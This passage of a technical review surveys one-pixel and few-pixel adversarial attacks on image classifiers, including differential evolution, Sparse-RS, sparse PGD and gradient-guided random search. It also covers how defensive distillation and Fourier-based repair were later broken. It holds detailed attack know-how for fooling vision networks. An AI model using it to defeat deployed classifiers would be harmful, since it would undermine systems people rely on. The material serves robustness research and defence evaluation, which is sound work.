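The quick search is heuristic and can miss attacks. It missed them for two digits on f1, reporting no attack just as it does for a digit that has none. Finding nothing is still strong evidence that a digit on this network has no attack, because only two of the 9,786 digits for which the quick search found nothing were vulnerable, or 0.02%. But Nam and Kil know this only because they also ran the full search. Anyone who runs only the quick search on a new network has to assume that its critical levels come in runs as long as those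 on f1. If the network erred only at level 137 of one pixel, a search of levels 0, 10, 20 and so on would miss it.

### From random pixels to differential evolution

A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants, and the first researchers to test single pixels in colour took samples. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Nina Narodytska and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time to a strong new colour and counted how often the network's answer became wrong. They sampled 1,000 test images from each collection and kept only those the network classified correctly. For each image they made half as many draws as it had pixels. With repeats allowed, the draws covered about 39% of the pixels on average, and each of these was tested with one new colour. This gives a fair estimate of how common critical pixels are for that colour,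 but when it finds none, most pixels and nearly all colours remain untried.

At the strongest setting, almost 80% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pixels were critical. But that setting gave each channel a value of 100 or −100 after normalisation, which ordinarily leaves values within a few units of zero. No valid picture contains such a colour, so a wrong answer there doesn't refute a claim about the L0 ball. At the mildest setting, changing a single pixel still made the network classify a car as a truck and a cat as a dog. Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST digits, which are mostly background, and in the larger 96 × 96 pictures of the STL10 dataset.

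*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made the attack famous. It replaced blind sampling with differential evolution, which improves a pool of candidates by combining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The search draws the positions of its 400 starting candidates evenly from the whole picture and their colours from a bell curve centred on mid-grey.

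In every round, each of the 400 candidates faces one challenger. To make a challenger, the program picks three candidates a, b and c at random and computes

$$\text{challenger} = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

for each of the five numbers. Suppose a puts the colour (200, 40, 60) at column 10, row 12, b puts (180, 100, 20) at column 14, row 20, and c puts (100, 60, 80) at column 8, row 16. The challenger then puts (240, 60, 30) at column 13, row 14.

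The program changes that pixel in the original picture and runs the classifier. The challenger replaces the candidate it faces if it scores better. A better score means a higher probability for one chosen wrong class on CIFAR-10, and a lower probability for the correct class on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The search ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if the probability passes a set threshold.

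While the candidates are far apart, b − c is large and the challengers land far from a. As the candidates cluster around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The search uses the classifier's probabilities but no gradients. A full run of 100 rounds takes 40,000 tries, about 0.0002% of the number of possible one-pixel variants of a CIFAR-10 picture.

Su and colleagues attacked 500 pictures on each of three CIFAR-10 networks. They ran the search once for each of the nine wrong classes and counted a picture as broken if any of the nine runs succeeded. This broke 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53% of the pictures, an average of 67.97%. By changing one pixel, they could make one network classify a picture of a dog as any of the nine other classes. On ImageNet they attacked AlexNet, an early and influential image network, and broke 16.04% of 105 photographs. With so few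 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 24%.

They also compared differential evolution with random one-pixel changes, which broke 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the pictures on the same three CIFAR-10 networks. The paper describes the random search both as 100 tries per picture and as 80,000 evaluations, so it is hard to tell how much of differential evolution's advantage comes from the method and how much from extra tries.

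### Weak networks and small pictures

The 67.97% figure is the best known in this literature and probably the least useful. It comes from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle that includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, some with bad pixels already in them. Su and colleagues also kept pictures that the networks misclassified before any attack. When they repeated the experiment using only correctly classified pictures from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the rates fell to 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. These are lower bounds on the share of breakable pictures, since Su and colleagues expect more rounds or a larger pool to break more.

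One could object that even the lower rates were measured on weak networks and tiny pictures. The three CIFAR-10 networks classified 85.6%, 87.2% and 83.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and AlexNet managed 57.3%. A network that makes so many errors probably has a small margin on many of the pictures it gets right, so a small change is enough to make it misclassify them. One pixel is also a larger part of a 32 × 32 picture than of a full-size photograph.

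The evidence on weak networks mostly supports the objection. Vargas and Su ran the same search on only correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures and broke 59% of them on LeNet but 33% on the stronger ResNet. Nam and Kil's networks, all more than 99.6% accurate, failed on about 1% to 2% of digits, even though the pictures were smaller still and the search was complete. The comparison between digits and CIFAR-10 is rough, because digits are easier to classify than photographs of animals and vehicles.

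One-pixel attacks also work on larger pictures, so small picture size does not fully explain their success. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, where one pixel is 0.002% of the picture. Differential evolution succeeded on 15.4% of the photographs against AlexNet, close to the original 16.04%. Against two later networks, VGG-16 and Inception V3, it succeeded on 11.1% and 7.1%, but with at most 10,000 tries per picture instead of 40,000. The smaller budget may account for some of the difference between the networks.

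The objection is about how common failures are, so it doesn't show that any of these networks is completely robust. But none of them had a defence, so their failures can't refute a claim about a defended network.

### How much depends on the search

Roith and colleagues ran five search methods on the same networks. The table gives the share of photographs that each method made the networks misclassify by changing one pixel.

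| Search method | Inception V3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| One candidate with random jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

Consensus-based optimisation moves a pool of candidates towards an average weighted in favour of the best ones, and adds random noise so that they keep exploring. It did about as well as differential evolution. The natural evolution strategy and consensus hopping sample around a single point to estimate a direction of improvement, similar to a gradient. They did worst on all three networks. Roith and colleagues remark that the scores in a one-pixel attack have little structure for a search to follow. This fits Vargas and Su's finding that a successful change usually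 fails when applied one pixel away.

On AlexNet, all five methods had the same limit of 40,000 tries per photograph, but the share of photographs they broke ranged from 1.7% to 15.4%. A tester who used only the natural evolution strategy would have reported that 98.3% of the photographs survived, although at least 15.4% could be broken.

A tester can depend less on the search method by trying only the eight extreme colours, but at every pixel. Roith and colleagues point out that this takes 2³ × 224² = 401,408 queries for a 224 × 224 picture, and that it is better than any heuristic search that would use more queries. This is ten times the AlexNet budget, which is practical for a tester with their own copy of the network.

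Attackers who query somebody else's classifier may have only a few thousand tries. In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) had a computer write part of the search procedure for such attackers. The procedure starts as a sketch, a program with blanks for conditions about the picture's pixels and the classifier's output. A condition might check how bright a pixel is or how far the last try lowered a score.

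Their system, OPPSLA, fills in the blanks for a given classifier using a set of training pictures. It looks for conditions that keep the number of queries low, using a random search inspired by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Such methods propose a random change, usually keep it if it helps, and occasionally accept a worse version to avoid getting stuck. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the finished programs matched the success rates of the best earlier attacks, often with about a tenth of the queries. A program written for one classifier also worked on others, whereas differential evolution starts over for every picture.

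Refuting a claim takes less work with a program that has already learned where to search, because the search is designed only once, before the attack. But a search that finds nothing is no more conclusive, because a program that has learned where ordinary networks tend to fail could easily search the wrong places on a network that fails elsewhere.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by published success rates, because the studies used different pictures, networks and definitions of success. Most studies used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or artificial pictures, and only four used highly diverse data. Morshed and colleagues think these simple conditions may make the attacks look more effective than they would be elsewhere. They rated 28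 of the studies as reproducible but found complete code for only two.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet. The review found virtually no standardised measurements on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate them to one another, or on the image part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Morshed and colleagues caution that this gap is not evidence that the newer designs are safer or more fragile. A claim that a vision transformer withstands every one-pixel change would therefore rest on very few published tests.

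## How do attacks search several pixels without trying every combination?

Trying all eight extreme colours at every position of a CIFAR-10 picture takes 8,192 runs of the network if only one pixel changes. Trying every combination for 20 pixels would take about 6 × 10⁵⁹ runs, and attackers usually limit themselves to about 10,000. So they start from one changed picture and try to improve it.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes all such attacks as local searches. The current state of a search is a set of N pixels and a new value for each. The search uses one rule to propose a change to this state and another to decide whether to accept it.

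The paper measures computation in forward passes, in which the network turns a picture into scores. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two forward passes.

### Random swaps

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, needs only the classifier's scores. With a budget of 20 pixels, it starts by giving 20 random pixels a random extreme colour each. Every later step has three parts:

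1. Pick some of the 20 pixels at random and restore their original colours.
2. Pick the same number of other pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Run the classifier on the result, and keep the new picture only if the loss has fallen.

The loss, often the margin, is a number that falls as the picture gets closer to a wrong answer. The search swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. With a budget of 20 pixels and a starting share of 80%, it swaps 16 pixels in the first steps and one at the end. Croce and colleagues compare this to the shrinking step size of gradient methods, where large steps make quick progress and small ones refine a picture that is nearly good enough. Every picture the search tries has the full N pixels changed, because changing more pixels should produce a wrong answer sooner.

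Sparse-RS works well on ordinary ImageNet networks. By changing 150 pixels, it fooled a VGG network on every picture the network had classified correctly, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, it raised the network's error rate to 98.2%. PGD₀, a gradient attack that changes every pixel and then keeps only the N most useful changes, reached 87.0% even with full access to the network.

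A run of 10,000 steps takes 10,000 forward passes. Progress slows late in the run, when the search swaps only one or two pixels at a time and few random swaps still help. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) found that the search was still improving at the 10,000-step limit and was weak when allowed fewer than about 100 steps.

### Why it helps to keep only improvements

An example from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Take a picture of 1,024 pixels and a budget of 20. Suppose that 50 of the pixels are helpful to the attacker, and that each of them lowers the margin by the same amount $a$ when it gets its best colour. The other pixels have no effect. With $h$ helpful pixels among the 20, the margin is

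$$m = m_0 - a\,h,$$

and the answer becomes wrong once $h$ reaches 10.

Consider first a search that has no information about which pixels are helpful and accepts every proposal. Each set it tries is no better than a random one, and a random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains at least ten is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}.$$

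At best, the search succeeds about once in 70 million steps. The formula counts some sets more than once, so the exact chance is lower, about one in 250 million.

Now let the search swap one random pixel at a time and keep only improvements. A swap improves the picture if it removes one of the 20 − h unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − h helpful pixels that are still outside the set. The probability is

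$$p_h = \frac{20-h}{20} \cdot \frac{50-h}{1004}.$$

For the first helpful pixel this is 5%, so the search needs about 20 steps to find it. The tenth takes about 45. Adding up the ten waits gives

$$\sum_{h=0}^{9} \frac{1}{p_h} \approx 300 \text{ steps.}$$

Neither search knows in advance which pixels will help, so the whole difference comes from keeping helpful pixels once they are found. Croce and colleagues had earlier proved a formula of the same form for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier. The formula also explains why the search slows near the end. If the attacker needed all 20 pixels to be helpful, the search would take about 2,070 steps, including about 650 for the last pixel alone.

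All this assumes that the pixels' effects add up, so that a set with five helpful pixels has a visibly lower margin than a set with four. In the small network described earlier, whitening pixel a or pixel b alone raised the margin, and only whitening both caused an error. A search that changes one pixel at a time would reject either change on its own and so never try both.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the assumption on 17 networks, using pictures that a search had reached. It compared the effect of each swap with the sum of the separately measured effects of removing the old pixel and adding the new one. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00. This is good evidence that single swaps are nearly additive, but weaker evidence for the example, which assumes that ten changes add up and that all the helpful pixels are equally useful.

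### Building on single-pixel tests

If the effects of changing individual pixels roughly add up, an attacker can learn a lot by testing pixels one at a time. GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, starts with the original picture and ranks its pixels by the size of their gradient, summed over the colour channels. It then goes down the list and tries all eight extreme colours at each pixel, keeping the best one if it lowers the margin and otherwise leaving the pixel unchanged.

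The attack needs scores from the target network and a gradient to rank the pixels. If the target's own gradient is unavailable, Wang and colleagues use one from a substitute network. Each pixel requires eight forward passes, so 20 pixels take 160 and a whole CIFAR-10 picture takes 8,192.

The original GreedyPixel has no pixel budget, which makes its success rates hard to compare with those of other attacks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it fooled the network on every picture with 318 queries on average, so it visited about 40 pixels per picture. The rival attack in that comparison could change only 10. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* enforced a budget by letting GreedyPixel work only on the first N pixels of its list. With N = 10 on another undefended CIFAR-10 network, GreedyPixel left 36.8% of the test images correctly classified, compared with 0.1% for Sparse-RS.

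GreedyPixel gets stuck because it can recolour a pixel but can't swap it for another. If the gradient at the original picture ranks the wrong pixels first, a limited budget goes to those pixels. Wang and colleagues allow the attack to refresh the ranking during a run, but their pseudocode always computes it from the original picture, so the ranking stays the same.

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, also starts with single pixels, trying the eight extreme colours at each one. It ranks these changes by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong answer. It then draws random combinations from the top 100 changes, first pairs, then triples, and so on up to 50 pixels. The draws favour higher-ranked changes, so the first is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth.

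CornerSearch is only loosely a local search, because it has no current state. Croce and Hein see this as an advantage because no draw depends on an earlier one, so the search can't get trapped and a graphics processor can test many combinations at once. But failed draws also don't guide later ones, so after 100,000 of them CornerSearch still samples from the same list. A change that does harm only in combination with others may never make the top 100.

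CornerSearch needs only the network's scores. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it fooled the network on 99.56% of the pictures that had been classified correctly, changing a median of two pixels. The other attacks for which Croce and Hein report a median needed between 3 and 47. But CornerSearch is slow. With their settings, it runs about 500,000 forward passes on a picture it fails to break. Zhong and Liu timed it at 604 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, against 59 minutes for Sparse-RS.

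### Following the gradient

An attacker with full access to the network can ask the gradient which pixels to change. The difficulty is that gradient methods take small steps, while a pixel is either in the set or out of it. Sparse PGD, by Zhong and Liu, gets around this by storing two things for every pixel in the picture: a score for whether to change it and a colour change to apply if it does. Only the N pixels with the highest scores actually change. Each step then goes as follows:

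1. Apply the stored colour changes to the N selected pixels, and run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient.
2. Move the stored colour changes a fixed distance in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely, and cut off any value that would leave the valid range.
3. Raise or lower each pixel's score according to the gradient multiplied by its stored colour change. This product predicts how much harm the pixel would do.
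4. Select the N pixels with the highest scores, and continue from there whether or not the picture is any closer to a wrong answer.

Suppose N is 2 and three pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the third score rises by 0.05, the selection stays the same, but if it rises by 0.15, the third pixel replaces the second. Small steps can therefore leave the selection unchanged. If it stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack has not succeeded, sparse PGD redraws all the scores at random.

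The attack comes in two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the N selected pixels. The unprojected version updates the stored colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when the attack selects it. Zhong and Liu found that the projected version is better at refining a good selection, while the unprojected version is better at finding new ones.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, which together need as much computation as three forward passes, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to 30,000 forward passes. In practice the attack is quicker than this suggests. Zhong and Liu measured 42 to 45 minutes for 1,000 pictures, less than Sparse-RS took. The attack was also much stronger than Sparse-RS when both had fewer than about 1,000 steps. This makes it useful for training networks on adversarial examples, where an attack must run on every batch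 of pictures.

Sparse PGD's weakness is that it doesn't check whether a step helped. If the gradient points the wrong way, sparse PGD follows it anyway, and the next step has a worse starting point. On two networks that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse PGD, it fooled them on far fewer images than Sparse-RS did.

The attack in Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, also needs full access but has a different aim, to make the number of changes as small as possible. An ordinary count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an entry changes, so it has no useful slope. σ-zero instead counts a change of size δ as

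$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 0.001}.$$

The attack counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can then lower the margin until the answer is wrong, and then reduce the count. After each step, the attack cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold while the picture is misclassified and lowers it otherwise. It continues from the latest picture whether or not that picture is misclassified, and stores the misclassified picture with the fewest changes. Cinà and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

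σ-zero counts changed channel entries instead of pixels, so it ranks a picture with 24 changed entries spread over 24 pixels above one with 30 changed entries in 10 pixels. If a test allows 20 changed pixels, only the second picture would be a success. This probably explains part of σ-zero's weak results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, where it left two to four times as many images unbroken as projected sparse PGD on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks. The rest may come from how much it relies on the gradient.

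### Why the gradient misleads for whole pixels

A small example shows how far off the gradient can be when a pixel changes completely. Suppose the margin depends on one greyscale pixel a, currently black, as

$$m(a) = 1 - a + 1.5a^2.$$

The slope at a = 0 is −1. It predicts that a change of 0.03 will lower the margin by 0.03, and the true fall is 0.029. It also predicts that a change to white will lower the margin by 1, to zero, but the margin actually rises to 1.5.

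The error bound of λC/2, introduced earlier, follows from adding up how far the gradient shifts along the way, at a rate of at most λ. If the attacker changes the pixel by $v$, then after a fraction $t$ of the way the gradient has shifted by at most $\lambda t \lVert v \rVert$. Over the whole change, the error is at most

$$\int_0^1 \lambda t \lVert v \rVert^2 \, dt = \frac{\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

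In the example, λ is 3 and C is 1, so the bound is 1.5. The predicted change is −1 and the true change is +0.5, so the error equals the bound.

For a linear classifier, the attacker could calculate each pixel's contribution $D_v$ and sort the pixels by it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* computes the same quantity with the gradient in place of the weights and calls it the add score, Φ. A pixel's Φ is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from adding it. The bound guarantees a real fall only if Φ is greater than λC/2. One pixel is guaranteed to be better than another only if its add score is higher by more than the sum of their error bounds.

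λ is unknown for these networks, and ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so the bound is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them. The paper therefore measured the errors by stopping searches shortly before step 1,000 and trying every possible single addition and removal on 64 unbroken pictures per network. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the gradient's predictions were perfect, and 0 means that they were useless. The last column shows how often the signs of the gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours for a new pixel, which guessing would do 12.5% of the time.

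| Networks | Size of the effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Best colour picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine defended CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| One undefended CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
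| Four defended ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |
| One undefended ImageNet network | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |

On every network, the gradient is a poor guide to how much a pixel will change the margin. On two of the defended ImageNet networks, it predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% of the ranking would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. On those networks, an attacker who always took the top pixel without checking its effect would tend to raise the margin instead of lowering it.

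On ImageNet, though, the gradient is fairly good for identifying which of the changed pixels contribute least. It also gives good colours on most networks, because that requires only the sign of the slope in each of three channels. By contrast, choosing the best place for a new pixel requires ranking about a thousand pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet.

### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

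*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which follows the structure of Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to choose its swaps. GRS starts from N random pixels. At each step it draws some pixels to remove, favouring those that seem to contribute least, and the same number to add, favouring those with high add scores. It uses the signs of the gradient to choose an extreme colour for each new pixel, then runs the network and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen.

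How strongly the draws favour the top of a ranking depends on a number called the temperature, T. If a pixel's score is z standard deviations above the average, GRS draws it with a probability proportional to

$$e^{z/T}.$$

T is 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. For removals, where the ranking is often more reliable, T is 1 and the same pixel is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen.

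A high temperature limits the damage from a bad ranking. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the improving pixels score half a standard deviation below the average. The paper's bound then guarantees that draws at T = 4 find an improving pixel at least 86% as often as blind draws. At T = 1, the guarantee drops to 37%.

On ImageNet the scores have far more extreme values than a bell curve, so the draws keep returning to a few top pixels. The gradient stays the same until GRS accepts a swap, so the search could keep proposing pixels it had already rejected. To avoid this, GRS doesn't propose a pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of other candidates.

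Each step uses three units of compute, as in sparse PGD. GRS can still reach a picture that no available swap improves. In 9 of 13 tests of an earlier version of the attack, two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts did better than one run of 23,000 steps, even though the two runs used less compute in total. This suggests that single runs get stuck, after which more steps seldom help.

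The paper tested which parts of GRS matter by removing them one at a time. When GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images left unbroken rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points across ten settings, five on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of five pixels, it rose from 6.0% to 17.5%. Every other change had a much smaller effect. Allowing repeated proposals raised the share by at most 4.0 points. In tests of the earlier version on CIFAR-10, using random colours raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels without the gradient raised it by 0.5 to 1.3.

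The ablation is consistent with the example of the 50 helpful pixels, but it doesn't show that accepting every step always weakens an attack this much. Sparse PGD also accepts every step, and its projected version left fewer images unbroken than the accept-everything version of GRS in all ten settings. On the undefended network with five pixels, it left 8.7% unbroken. Sparse PGD probably does better because it carries its pixel scores over from step to step, so past gradients still influence the selection. GRS makes a fresh random draw each time and depends on the acceptance rule to preserve its progress.

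### Combining attacks that fail in different places

Zhong and Liu found that sparse PGD was the stronger attack on networks trained to resist changes of small Euclidean length or small summed size, while Sparse-RS was stronger on those trained against max-norm or sparse changes. A tester who used only one of them would overrate some defences without knowing in advance which.

Sparse-AutoAttack therefore combines the attacks, as AutoAttack does for other kinds of change. It runs unprojected sparse PGD, then projected sparse PGD, then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 steps each. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds, and later attacks skip images that are already broken. An image that none of them breaks requires computation equivalent to 70,000 forward passes, since the three attacks use 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 per step. Testing 1,000 images took 148 minutes on a network that resisted most of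 the attacks.

The ensemble needs full access to the network because two of its three members use gradients. It can't do worse than its best member, and the members differ enough to make combining them worthwhile. In the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, each member was the best of the three on some network and far behind the ensemble on another.

Zhong and Liu attribute the failures of sparse PGD to gradient masking, made worse by the shape of the L0 ball, which often forces the search away from the direction of the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* mainly blames the acceptance rule, since a misleading gradient does limited harm to an attack that checks every step. The results of GRS support this. On the two networks trained against sparse PGD, the gradient's predictions tended to be the reverse of the truth, yet GRS did about as well as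 Sparse-RS on one and better on the other. The paper has no explanation for why its gradient-based choices still helped on the second network.

If a defended network survives sparse PGD, its gradient may be misleading, and an attack that checks its steps could still break the network.

In 17 of 18 main settings, a single run of GRS was within one percentage point of the whole sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or stronger, and in eight of them it was stronger by more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 pictures, while running the ensemble's three members in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

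But each attack breaks some pictures that the other misses. The CIFAR-10 tests covered 13 combinations of network and budget, with 1,000 or 2,000 pictures each, for about 21,000 cases in all. GRS broke 455 pictures that all three members of the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed.

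## How have defences fared when several pixels are changed?

Defences built specifically against few-pixel changes are rare, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) remark in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Attackers have broken two of the best known, and in both cases the original tests had missed attacks that work. Most current defended networks are not claimed to resist few-pixel changes, but researchers have measured how well they do.

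### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that a new training method, defensive distillation, almost stopped a few-pixel attack. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They tested 100 pictures from each collection, attacking each one nine times, once for every wrong class. The attack could change at most 112 entries, which is 14% of the pixels in an MNIST digit. They thought that people or detection software would notice larger changes.

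Their attack picks pixels greedily. It uses the gradient to estimate which two pixels would do most to raise the target class's score and lower the others, sets both to an extreme value, and repeats.

Defensive distillation changes how the network turns its scores into probabilities. The usual formula is called softmax, and distillation adds a temperature T to it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}.$$

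The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training pictures with probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one". The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on these labels at the same temperature, but sets the temperature back to 1 when using the network. This changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than 1.4 percentage points.

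Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network less sensitive to changes in its input, and the gradients seemed to confirm this. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with distillation, compared with eight without it.

The tiny gradients were a result of rounding rather than evidence of robustness. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the total size of the scores averaged 482 with distillation and 5.8 without. Suppose "seven" would normally get a score of 5 and "one" a score of 3, and distillation turns these into 500 and 300. At T = 1, the probability of "one" is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A small change to the picture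 leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Scaling up a network's scores doesn't make it harder to fool. If every score is multiplied by 100, so is the margin, and its sign stays the same for every possible picture. The same N-pixel changes therefore still succeed, but an attack that relies on the gradient of the probabilities can no longer find them.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient. They also simplified its formula and let it pick one pixel at a time. Against a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, about a third of the number the original test allowed. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time, changing 45 pixels on average. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they tuned the attack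 to distilled networks.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) described a stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and removes pixels one by one:

1. Find a change of small Euclidean length that produces the target class, using only the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by its change, to estimate how much the pixel contributes.
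3. Restore the pixel that contributes least, and forbid any further change to it.
4. Repeat until step 1 fails, and keep the last picture that worked.

This attack succeeded for every target class on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table gives the average number of whole pixels it changed.

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
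|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Random wrong class | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Hardest wrong class | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |

Distillation forced the attacker to change between 1.5 and 5 more pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues had reported a far larger increase on MNIST, where the average share of pixels needed rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, or from about 12 pixels to 110. Their attack stopped after 112 pixels, so the average of 110 probably reflects mostly failed searches.

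Attackers could fool the distilled network even without its gradient. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and found that these also fooled the distilled network. They rounded the altered pictures to 256 brightness levels, so the failures don't depend on values that an image file can't store.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on all pixels at once, still failed on distilled networks after the scores had been divided by 100. Someone who had tried only this attack with only this repair might have concluded that distillation worked.

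### Repairing the picture first

A defender can also try to undo the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, did this with a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. A few strong waves are usually enough to describe a natural picture, which is why JPEG compression works. For MNIST, Bafna and colleagues kept the 40 strongest of 784 waves and trained the classifier on the compressed pictures.

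A few altered pixels have the opposite structure, because it takes many waves to describe an isolated bright dot. The defence therefore tries to split the attacked picture $y$ into a part made of $r$ waves and a part made of N changed pixels. It starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two updates, each based on the previous round:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \text{the } r \text{ largest entries of } F(y - e), \qquad e \leftarrow \text{the } N \text{ largest entries of } y - F^{-1}\hat{x}.$$

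Here F is the transform into waves, $\hat{x}$ is the estimate of the original picture's waves, and $e$ is the estimate of the attacker's changes. The classifier then receives the picture rebuilt from $\hat{x}$.

Bafna and colleagues proved that this recovers the strongest waves closely, whichever N pixels the attacker changes and whatever their new values. The error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{rN/V}$ times the size of the discarded waves, as long as N is at most some constant times V/r. The theorem leaves the constants open, but one step of the proof requires

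$$\sqrt{\frac{9\,r\,N}{V}} \le 0.19.$$

With 40 waves, 784 pixels and a single changed pixel, the left side is already 0.68, so the proof as written covers no N-pixel attack on the digits Bafna and colleagues tested. The proof is also about recovering the picture, not classifying it. They say only that a close reconstruction should intuitively improve accuracy.

The evidence for the defence was therefore experimental. Bafna and colleagues ran the attack that Papernot's team had used, allowing it to change up to 55 pixels, and the network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.7% to 31.1%. Repairing the pictures raised it to 77.7%. Carlini and Wagner's pixel-removing attack fooled the network on every digit, and the repair brought accuracy back to 72.8%. In that test, the defence was given the number of pixels changed in each picture.

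Both attacks targeted only the classifier, not the repair. Bafna and colleagues saw that an attacker might design changes to survive the repair, but thought it unclear how, because they believed it had no usable gradient. They suggested starting the algorithm from random values as a precaution, but did not do so in their experiments.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the repair does have a gradient, because every step of the algorithm was already differentiable. They rewrote the algorithm so that it could be placed in front of the classifier, treated the two as a single network, and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on it without further changes. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as the 15 they cite for an undefended network.

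The comparison with 15 is rough, because Carlini and Wagner aimed at particular wrong classes, while Tramèr and colleagues accepted any wrong answer. The defence may therefore have made some difference. But if about half the digits are misclassified after 15 changes, the accuracy after 55 changes must be far below 77.7%.

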